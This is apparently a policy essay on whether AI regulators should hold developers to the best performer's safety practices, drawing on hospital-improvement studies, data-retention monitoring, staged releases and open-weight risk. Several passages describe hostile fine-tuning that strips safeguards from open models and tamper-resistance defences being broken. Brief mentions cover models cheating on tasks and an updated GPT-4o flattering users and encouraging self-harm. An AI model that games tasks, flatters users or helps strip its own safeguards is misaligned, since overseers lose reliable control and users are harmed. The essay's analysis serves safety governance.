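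Even hospitals with plenty of room for improvement do not always benefit. An American programme chose intensive care units because their infection rates were high, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. Even so, *Multistate programme to reduce catheter-associated infections in intensive care units* (Meddings, Greene and colleagues, 2020) found no significant reduction in infections in the first two of the programme's six planned groups.

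### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and giving antibiotics on time. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients treated before its introduction with 3,955 treated after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control hospitals. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

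Ontario's hospitals then adopted checklists within a short period, as the province began requiring them to report publicly how often they used one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues had found.

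Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but a nurse who ticked the boxes alone would be reported the same way as a team that stopped to talk through each item. Three months may also have been too short for surgical teams to change their habits. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* reports that the odds of death fell by almost 30% at a Chilean teaching hospital, which raises the possibility that checklists help most where standards of care are not yet high.

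Slower introductions have had better results. In Scotland, hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a national safety programme that lasted years, and deaths after surgery fell by 36.6%, according to the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation.

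In South Carolina, a team that included Haynes offered hospitals a twelve-part programme for introducing surgical checklists, because earlier large-scale introductions had produced uneven results. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2017) describes leadership teams of clinicians and executives at each hospital. The death rate fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme and rose slightly at the others. The 14 hospitals had volunteered and finished a demanding course, so they may have been better at improving in general. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery.

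### Paying hospitals to match the best

Since 2013 Medicare has withheld a share of hospitals' payments, now 2%, and redistributed it according to their performance. On most measures, the benchmark is the average result of the top tenth of hospitals, and the lower threshold is the median. A hospital earns points for where its result falls between the two or for improving on its own past record, whichever gives more.

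Suppose the threshold (the median) on some measure is 60, the benchmark is 90, and a hospital improves from 40 to 66. It earns 2 points out of 10 for achievement because it is barely above the threshold. It earns 5 for improvement because it has closed about half of the gap between its old score and the benchmark. A regulator could score AI developers the same way to give a company far behind the leader a reason to improve before it can catch up.

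The scheme has had little visible effect on deaths. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* reports that Figueroa and colleagues (2016) studied 4,267 hospitals, of which 1,348 were exempt. They found no significant difference between exempt and non-exempt hospitals in how death rates changed for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Ryan and colleagues (2017) found no significant gain in care processes or patients' experience, and a reduction in deaths only for pneumonia. The exempt hospitals were mostly small and rural, so they are an imperfect comparison. To avoid this weakness, *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* compared hospitals that depended more or less heavily on Medicare.

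The heart-attack campaign had given hospitals a few specific changes to make. Medicare's scheme showed them how far behind they were on many measures, put little money at stake and left them to work out how to improve. A regulator that fined AI developers for scoring below the leader on a broad safety index might see just as little improvement.

### What separates the cases

| Attempt | What hospitals or doctors copied | Result | Comparison |
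|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama doctors | A target | Vaccination up 18 points, against 6 | Randomised |
| Heart-attack campaign | A target and methods | Much faster treatment, deaths unchanged | None |
| Michigan | Procedures and a support programme | Infections down 66% | None |
| England | The same procedures, with less support | Infections down 60%, in line with the trend | Units waiting to join |
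| Eight surgical hospitals | A checklist | Deaths down by almost half | None |
| Ontario | A checklist | No significant change | None |
| Medicare payments | A target with money attached | No clear effect on most deaths | Exempt hospitals |

The studies that reported the most striking reductions in harm had no comparison group, so they probably overstate how much copying the best hospitals helped. Michigan's result is the most convincing of these because a randomised trial later supported it.

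It also helped that doctors understood why the Michigan procedures worked. Chlorhexidine kills bacteria on the skin whoever applies it. Some AI safety practices are similarly direct. For example, limiting the number of employees who can copy a model's weights removes opportunities for theft at any company. Embedded evaluators reduce risk only if they find something important and managers act on it, and both depend on the company. Success at one developer is therefore a stronger reason to expect every developer to limit access than to expect evaluators to bring the same benefit elsewhere.

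Infections are also easier to count than most of the harms that worry AI regulators. Developers have no comparable count for catastrophes, but they can count smaller failures, such as how often a model cheats on a fixed set of tasks or how often testers get past its safeguards. As in Michigan, someone outside the team responsible should do the counting. A developer that searches less thoroughly for cheating will report less of it, just as a hospital unit that takes fewer blood cultures will report fewer infections.

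England's experience suggests caution when a developer adopts a practice and its next model cheats less, because the model might have improved anyway. A regulator could check whether models from developers without the practice improved as much over the same period. With only 12 developers, this comparison would detect large effects at best. If a regulator randomly assigned six of them a practice that had no effect, the chance that all six would do better than every one of the other six would be 1 in 924. But developers choose their own practices, and the first to adopt one may be the most careful in other ways too.

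Hospitals often had to adapt a practice before their staff would use it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found units that reached good standards in different ways, some without the programme. This supports letting AI developers organise a practice in their own way, but they could also remove the part that makes it work. Eleven of the English units responded to the programme mainly or only by collecting data, although it was supposed to change how staff behaved. An AI company could similarly give embedded evaluators desks and company laptops but deny them the documents or conversations they ask for. A regulator should therefore specify the few features that a practice depends on and let developers decide the rest.

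A regulator could check whether a safety practice is really in use by asking when it last changed a decision. In Michigan, staff could stop a senior doctor from inserting a line. The regulator could ask an AI developer for cases in which its safety team delayed a release or limited who could use a model. A company with no such cases may have had no reason to intervene, but if its rivals have several, it should be able to explain the difference.

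The lesson about mutual support is the hardest to apply to AI. Hospitals in the heart-attack campaign lost little by telling each other how they had sped up treatment. A dozen AI developers are easier to bring together than 900 hospitals, but they are rivals, and details of one company's safety work can help another build more capable models. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this reason. Evaluators who work inside several developers could carry methods from one to another, as the Johns Hopkins team did in Michigan, if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

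## When business models differ

Hospitals mostly do the same kind of work, so a procedure that prevents infections in one intensive care unit has a fair chance of working in another. AI developers sell different products. IBM sells models to companies, Midjourney sells images to the public, and OpenAI runs a consumer chatbot and sells model access to programmers and large businesses. A developer that lacks a safety practice can therefore object that the practice suits the best performer's business but not its own.

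A business model is a choice, and utility regulators do not usually adjust for choices. But ignoring it altogether would lead to some pointless requirements, such as parental controls on a service that only companies can buy. A regulator can sort these objections by asking what the difference changes:

1. **The risk.** If children cannot use a service, it needs fewer protections for children.
2. **The means of reducing the risk.** A developer that deletes its customers' data at once cannot search the data for misuse a week later, so it needs another method.
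3. **Only the company's motive.** If a developer's customers never ask about safety, it has less to gain from a safety practice, but the practice would work just as well.

Only differences in risk or means justify a different expectation. A difference in risk can raise the expectation as well as lower it. A difference in means changes the method, but the developer should still achieve the same result. A company with little motive to adopt a practice should still be expected to adopt it, and an outside expectation is more useful in that case because the company is unlikely to act unprompted.

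### Companies that sell to businesses disclose more

Wan and colleagues sorted the 13 developers in their transparency index by what they offer. They counted a company as hybrid if it had both a consumer app in Google's Play Store and its own API, an interface through which programmers use its flagship model. A company with only the API counted as enterprise-focused, and one with only the app as consumer-focused.

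| Business model | Companies and scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68 |
| Hybrid | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30 |
| Consumer-focused | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 23 |

The top three companies, all enterprise-focused, average 78. The next seven average 36. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety non-profit supported by AI companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

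Selling to businesses does not by itself make a company open. Amazon focuses on business customers, but its results matched Google's on 82 of the 100 indicators and IBM's on only 44.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney met none, so market conditions neither force nor prevent disclosure of this information. The researchers also think customers play a part. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it wants to know about the training data and the tests, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. This difference in motive may explain why consumer companies disclose less, but it does not excuse them.

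One company declined to take part in the index, saying that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. That is hard to believe, because the three highest scores went to enterprise-focused companies.

IBM and Writer, whose model cost $7–8 million, may also have less to lose from disclosure than developers that spend far more on their models. Google told the index team that exact figures for computing power could reveal its approach to competitors. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power also disclose the least about it. The scores partly support this explanation. Anthropic finished 49 points behind IBM, and 31 of those points came from the indicators on resources, which cover many of the trade secrets.

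Trade secrets explain much less of the difference between developers on the other indicators. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI disclose which outside parties they contract with to evaluate risks, but Google and Meta do not. Naming an evaluator reveals very little to a competitor about how to train a model. The difference seems to reflect priorities, and a regulator could reasonably expect every developer to name its evaluators.

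Google gives two reasons for not publishing its computing figures. The first is that it would lose trade secrets, which gives it a commercial motive to object. Google also argues that attackers could use the figures to reverse-engineer its models and find weaknesses. A regulator should examine this second claim because it concerns risk. If this claim holds up, Google could give the figures to the regulator in confidence instead of publishing them.

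### Leaders outside the top five

A developer with highly capable models might also reject comparisons with companies whose models are weaker. But in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, some of the seven companies outside the leading five had the top scores for ordinary management practices. NVIDIA scored highest for emergency procedures, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Microsoft scored highest for naming the executives responsible for risks and for internal audit, on which OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored zero. The seven companies are not better in general, since they had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria and would have led on about 38 if every company had been equally likely to lead.

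Whether these companies are worth copying or just face less pressure to keep their promises depends on the promise. A company whose models are years away from being dangerous has to do little to keep a promise to stop training if one becomes dangerous. But a company that promises annual external audits, as G42 has, must undergo them however weak its models are.

Companies with weak models don't always promise a lot, which suggests that having a weak model doesn't make every promise easy to make. Cohere and Magic, both outside the leading five, had the two lowest scores for risk governance. Stelling and colleagues note that companies with less capable models may also face less pressure to document their risk management. G42's high scores may have another cause, since SaferAI helped write its framework.

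None of these management practices depends on having a weak model, and a more dangerous model makes an audit more valuable. A regulator could therefore ask OpenAI why it does not promise internal audits when Microsoft does, but it should first ask Microsoft for evidence that its auditors examine AI risks, because Microsoft's framework is unclear about this.

### Monitoring customers whose data the developer does not keep

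Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them. This makes some misuse hard to detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may point to a cyberattack.

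In June 2026 Anthropic decided to require customers to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated. The rule changed nothing for consumer subscribers, whose data Anthropic already kept. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

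OpenAI did not follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system the company previewed in August. Customers keep their data on infrastructure they control, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and report the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI, without showing its staff the conversations.

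Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as a retreat after customers objected. The customers had contractual and regulatory concerns as well as a general wish for privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Regulated industries also have strict rules about who may read material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports.

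These customers' obligations change how a developer can monitor their use, but the risk remains because a criminal can steal a bank's login and use the model through the bank's account. Anthropic's fear of losing business concerns its motive, and it would have less to fear if its competitors had the same duty.

Every developer selling access to a model with dangerous capabilities can fairly be expected to be able to detect misuse spread over many requests, wherever the data is stored. A rule copied from Anthropic's policy in June would have required developers to store the data themselves for 30 days. Within three months, both companies had announced ways to do without that storage.

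The two systems differ in who learns about a problem. Anthropic's system sends warnings to the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the warnings contain no prompts or responses, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's login, because the customer will want to stop them, but badly if the customer is misusing the model. A regulator should therefore want the developer to receive at least a limited warning too, as OpenAI does in its design.

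Neither company's announcement includes figures on how much misuse its system catches. A regulator could have testers stage attacks across several accounts and count how many each system detects. The regulator should also limit how long temporary exemptions last. Anthropic's system entered public beta in November, and the company's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models during the transition. Automated checks still screen those customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for longer patterns.

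### Holding back a powerful model

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Anthropic has also limited later Mythos models to approved partners, but it now pairs each of them with a Fable model that anyone can use, and it describes Fable 5.1 as being in the same class as Mythos. Anthropic's example therefore supports releasing a powerful model in stages or versions more than it supports keeping one from the public indefinitely.

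A company that mainly serves consumers and has no business partners would need time to find and vet some, but it can keep a new model out of its app in the meantime. Google, which has an enormous consumer business, told Wan and colleagues that it may release a model first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users.

The consumer company would also lose more revenue by waiting than a business supplier, which can charge its partners in the meantime. That gives the consumer company a stronger motive not to wait, but it doesn't lower the risk. If anything, the consumer business model makes the risk greater, because anyone can sign up for a consumer app.

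A developer has a better argument if a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, because its own release may then add little risk. Several safety frameworks allow this argument. Google DeepMind's lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat. Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who worry that such provisions could weaken standards across the industry, since each release gives the next company a reason to lower its own.

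If a company defends a release by arguing that a rival's model can give the same dangerous help, a regulator should accept the argument only if tests show that people can already get that help from the rival's product with its safeguards switched on. Otherwise a company could cite a rival's protected model to justify releasing an unprotected one.

If tests show a large increase in a dangerous ability, it is fair to expect the developer to restrict access to the model until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough for a wider release. It could delay the model altogether instead of running a partner programme, but early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. The financial technology company FIS, for example, tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. FIS's competitors may want the same chance, so a developer that chooses partners should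 publish its criteria.

### Protecting children

Children are likely to use any popular chatbot, but few buy access to an API. The risk to children is therefore lower for a developer that sells only to programmers, but a programmer might still use the model in a homework app or a talking toy.

Business models also affect which protections a developer can offer. A company that runs a chatbot deals directly with its users and can offer parental controls, which OpenAI (2025) lists among its protections for young people. A developer that sells only an API usually sees requests from an app without knowing who typed them. The company that makes the app can find out more easily.

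Some duties should still apply to every developer. American law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse so that staff can review them, even for customers with zero data retention. A developer can therefore promise strict privacy and still make an exception for a severe harm. Every developer should also train its models to refuse to produce such material, since the harm is the same whether the request comes through a chatbot or an API.

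Parental controls and tests of how a model treats young users are fair expectations for consumer chatbots. Google says it does additional testing before releasing a product to people under 18. A developer that sells only an API should instead require customers whose apps reach children to provide these protections, give them the tools to do so, and cut off those that refuse. Most developers already offer customers some help of this kind. In the transparency index, companies scored 75% on average for disclosing safeguards and guidance for those who build on their models, the highest average of its main topics.

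When one company makes the model and another makes the app, some safeguards may be missed because each company assumes the other is handling them. In the foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the co-chairs of the Attorney General Alliance's AI task force argue that no single technical control is enough, and they want a combination of detection, refusals, human oversight and constant adaptation. A regulator should therefore specify which company is responsible for each safeguard.

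Hybrid companies, seven of the 13 in the index, should meet both sets of expectations, each for the service it fits. OpenAI is an obvious candidate for best performer on the consumer side because it has published detailed plans and includes youth safety in its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). But these documents only show what OpenAI has committed to do, so before holding other chatbot companies to its example, a regulator should find out how many families use OpenAI's parental controls and how easily a teenager can get around them.

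## When some developers release model weights and others do not

Moonshot and OpenAI both sell coding models to programmers, but Moonshot publishes the weights of its best model, while OpenAI keeps its best models closed. If OpenAI performs best on some safety practice, then before expecting the same of Moonshot, a regulator has to find out whether the practice depends on controlling the model after release.

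### Which practices depend on control

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes through each stage of risk management and identifies the practices that fail once a model's weights are public. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Z.AI has an interest in lenient rules for open release, but the framework suggests stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones.

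| Does it transfer? | Practice | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Nothing |
| Unchanged | Publishing a safety framework | Nothing |
| Unchanged | Protecting whistleblowers | Nothing |
| In another form | Filtering training data | It matters more, because users can switch off other filters |
| In another form | Testing safeguards | Testers also have to retrain the model as an attacker might |
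| No | Monitoring accounts | Most users have no account with the developer |
| No | Withdrawing a model | Existing copies stay in use |
| No | Updating filters | Users decide whether to install the update |

The practices that transfer unchanged to developers that release weights take place inside the company or before release, so they don't depend on who later holds copies of the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American governments' AI institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The institutes could give K3 the same test as the closed models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models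 averaged 76.2%. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Releasing weights does not excuse a developer for skipping such tests or having no whistleblowing policy.

Other practices serve the same purpose but take a different form when weights are released. Closed developers can screen users' requests and the model's answers, and most leading ones also do some basic filtering of training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). A developer that releases weights can include a screening tool, but users can leave it out, so the developer has to rely much more on what the model learned in training.

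Open models need different testing because users can alter them by fine-tuning, or training them further on new examples. A closed developer can test its model with the safeguards on, as users will encounter it, but an open developer also has to test what a skilled and hostile user could turn the model into. Most misusers lack that skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that they can download an altered version published by a single expert team. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

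The practices that can't transfer to open-weight models all require users' requests to pass through the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues give an example from OpenAI. After the company updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and every existing copy would have kept working even if OpenAI had stopped distributing it.

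Many developers that release weights also run their own service. Moonshot sells access to its models through an API, and a regulator can expect it to monitor those customers as OpenAI monitors its own. Criminals can avoid the service by downloading the weights, but some won't bother or won't have the computers to run such a large model. Developers can also search public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. Sites that host models can remove dangerous versions, although Casper and colleagues say that these sites can struggle to find them.

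### How long built-in protections last

If a model never learns how to make a biological weapon, an attacker has less to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of documents and others on the same collection without texts related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. A more selective filter, which used a small classifier to check documents flagged by a keyword list, took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

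The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the model's parameters) of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as protections added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid those other protections but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is useful because a business can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when adapting it for its own work.

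But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied this way. The researchers also measured factual knowledge about biology, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. And the models were much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many.

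Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear how well filtering can work for hacking, because defending software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code, so other researchers could examine the result. In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged it by showing that an unfiltered model, which has seen all the dangerous texts, can with little effort be made to look about as resistant as a filtered one by changing the mathematical form of its parameters. The original test may therefore have measured how easily training could change the model rather than how much the model didn't know. The paper concludes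 that filtering may add little or no lasting resistance. A filtered model still knows less when it is released, but researchers now dispute how hard it is to teach it what was filtered out.

Another approach is to train a model to do worse on certain texts, which goes further than leaving them out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER* with medical texts, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while the models were learning everything else. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. Nobody knows yet whether the advantage holds in a model the size of K3.

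Tests of these protections are unreliable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that repeating the original tests of two well-known defences with small changes, such as a different random starting point, overturned the conclusions. It also points out that the attacker decides how long to keep training. *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a common set of tests, repeats a finding by Casper and colleagues that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside teams usually break the best defences within several hundred. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

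A regulator could reasonably expect open developers to filter information about biological dangers out of their training data, since filtering costs little and does little harm to the model's other abilities. But it shouldn't accept filtering as proof that the model will stay safe. No developer has yet shown that a safeguard can last in a highly capable open model, so the others have no best performer to copy.

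### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI offers an example of how to test an open model before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas.

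OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On the first question, OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that its own testers had not managed to reach that level. On the second, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may have slightly advanced what open models could do in biology, and say that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

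OpenAI both ran the tests and interpreted the results. The tests covered two kinds of danger and used the training methods of 2025, but people can apply better methods to the same weights later. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. OpenAI is therefore the best performer on this practice, although it keeps its strongest models closed.

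Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot could adopt the practice, since it takes place before release. Lacking OpenAI's expertise in fine-tuning would be a poor reason to skip the test, but it would make the result less trustworthy, because a weaker team would find less of what a strong attacker could achieve. A developer without that expertise could hire outside testers or give government institutes early access to the weights.

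### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October 2026 and as downloadable weights in November. The model is a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the main stage. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

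Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test asks a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and allows three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
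| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Removing the material may have had so little effect because the ability to find flaws in software comes partly from general skill with software.

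According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, it met this aim. Without the cuts to its hacking ability, the model would also have beaten DeepSeek's open model, which the released version does not. Anyone can now test the released version, but only Moonshot has the uncut one, so outsiders can't check how much the cuts reduced that ability. Comparing the two versions also doesn't show how much hacking ability further training would restore.

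Moonshot has shown that an open developer can measure a dangerous ability, reduce it and publish the results from before and after the reduction while staying competitive at coding. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator could expect other open developers to publish the same comparison, but it has much less reason to treat a 9.5-point reduction in the dangerous ability as enough.

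### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Developers that release model weights are ahead on some practices, because anyone who downloads a model can study its internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and publish what they find. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive findings, but Moonshot has no similar power over a researcher who has downloaded K3. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

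The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Accepted ways to do so include publishing the weights and providing access through an API or on the company's premises. If a closed developer says that outsiders can't study its model in depth, a regulator can ask why it doesn't offer vetted researchers access on its own machines.

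Evaluators cannot use released weights to learn about a company's unreleased models or how its managers make decisions. Downloading Claude's weights would not have let METR study how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. A developer that releases its weights therefore still has a reason to host evaluators in its offices.

Publishing weights doesn't make a company open about other things. In the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, two of the five developers with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs, average 81 points out of 100, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30. All five together average 50, against 35 for the eight developers with closed flagships, but without IBM the open average drops to 39.

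IBM and AI21 Labs both sell mainly to businesses, which may explain their scores better than openness does. The 51-point gap between the two groups of open developers is much wider than the gap between open and closed developers. Meta can't defend a low score by pointing to its open release, because IBM also releases openly and discloses three times as much.

### How an open release lowers the duty of closed developers

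Under Commitment 6 of the EU Code, signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. For an open model, the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights.

Suppose company B has a closed model that scores 60 on an overall measure of capability, and the best open model scores 50. Commitment 6 requires B to guard its weights. If company A then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, B no longer has that duty, although its own model is as dangerous as before. When regulators compare companies, the most careful one usually raises what they expect of the rest, but here an open release removes the duty for every weaker model.

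The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. It covers only security, so B still has to assess its model's risks, put safeguards in place and report serious incidents. It also does not exempt the developers of the strongest closed models, because those models are still ahead of the open ones.

It can be hard to tell which of two models is inferior, however. K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on the coding test, but a model that is behind in coding can be ahead in biology. If a regulator applied the exemption on the basis of a general score, a company could stop guarding a model that would be unusually useful to someone making a weapon. It would be safer to require the open model to be at least as capable in every dangerous area. It would also be unwise for B to dismantle its security, which it may need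 again soon. A company can't rebuild strong protection in the few weeks before its next model overtakes the open ones.

### Is openness a choice or a circumstance?

Regulators usually adjust for factors outside a company's control, but critics of open developers say that releasing weights is clearly within it. A company can open a closed model later, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Because of the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any point before publishing them. On this view, a developer that gives up the ability to monitor and withdraw its model should answer for the consequences, especially since other people bear most of the harm.

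Defenders of openness reply that other people also receive most of the benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and people can use one where the internet is unreliable. Developers can adapt it to languages that the large companies neglect. Security teams can use it to inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Open release also makes power over AI less concentrated in a few firms. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in *EU AI Act*, its comment on a draft of the Code, that an open exchange of evaluation results is indispensable to improving safety. If a regulator required every developer to monitor every user, it would ban open release without weighing these benefits.

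That is a good argument against copying a closed developer's methods into a rule for everyone. It is a weaker argument for accepting more risk, because a person harmed by a cyberattack is no better off if the attacker used an open model. Some of the benefits also don't require full release. For example, vetted researchers can study a model under staged access, though a hospital that has to keep its data on its own computers needs the weights.

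Many defenders of openness argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety frameworks already allow a similar argument. Tse and colleagues would base the scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. Open models that surpass them would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, and those well behind would get a simplified evaluation.

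The result depends heavily on which models a release is compared with. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models are protected, so a criminal may not get the same help from them. Comparing a release with other open models avoids this problem but allows small increases to add up. If each release may be 5 points more dangerous than the last, eight releases can add 40 points without any single increase looking serious. Moonshot's principle has no fixed ceiling either, because the limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model. A regulator could deal with this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline.

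It could also require an equal outcome and let the developer choose how to achieve it. The Code partly does this. It requires safeguards that are robust enough for the way a company releases its model, including against fine-tuning, and it says that alternative methods with equal or better results deserve recognition.

In a hypothetical test of how much a model helps with biological weapons, a model passes if a determined attacker can get no more than 20 points out of it. A closed model scores 60 without its safeguards, but testers who try to get around them never get above 15, so it passes as long as nobody can steal the weights. An open model scores 10 as released because it refuses most requests, but 45 after hostile fine-tuning, so it fails. If its developer retrains it without the dangerous material and it then scores 12 after the same fine-tuning, it passes.

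This approach holds open developers to the same limit as others, because releasing weights is their choice, but takes openness into account when deciding how they may meet it. An open developer would also need a wider safety margin, as Tse and colleagues recommend, because it can't correct a mistake after release and tests of whether protections last are unreliable.

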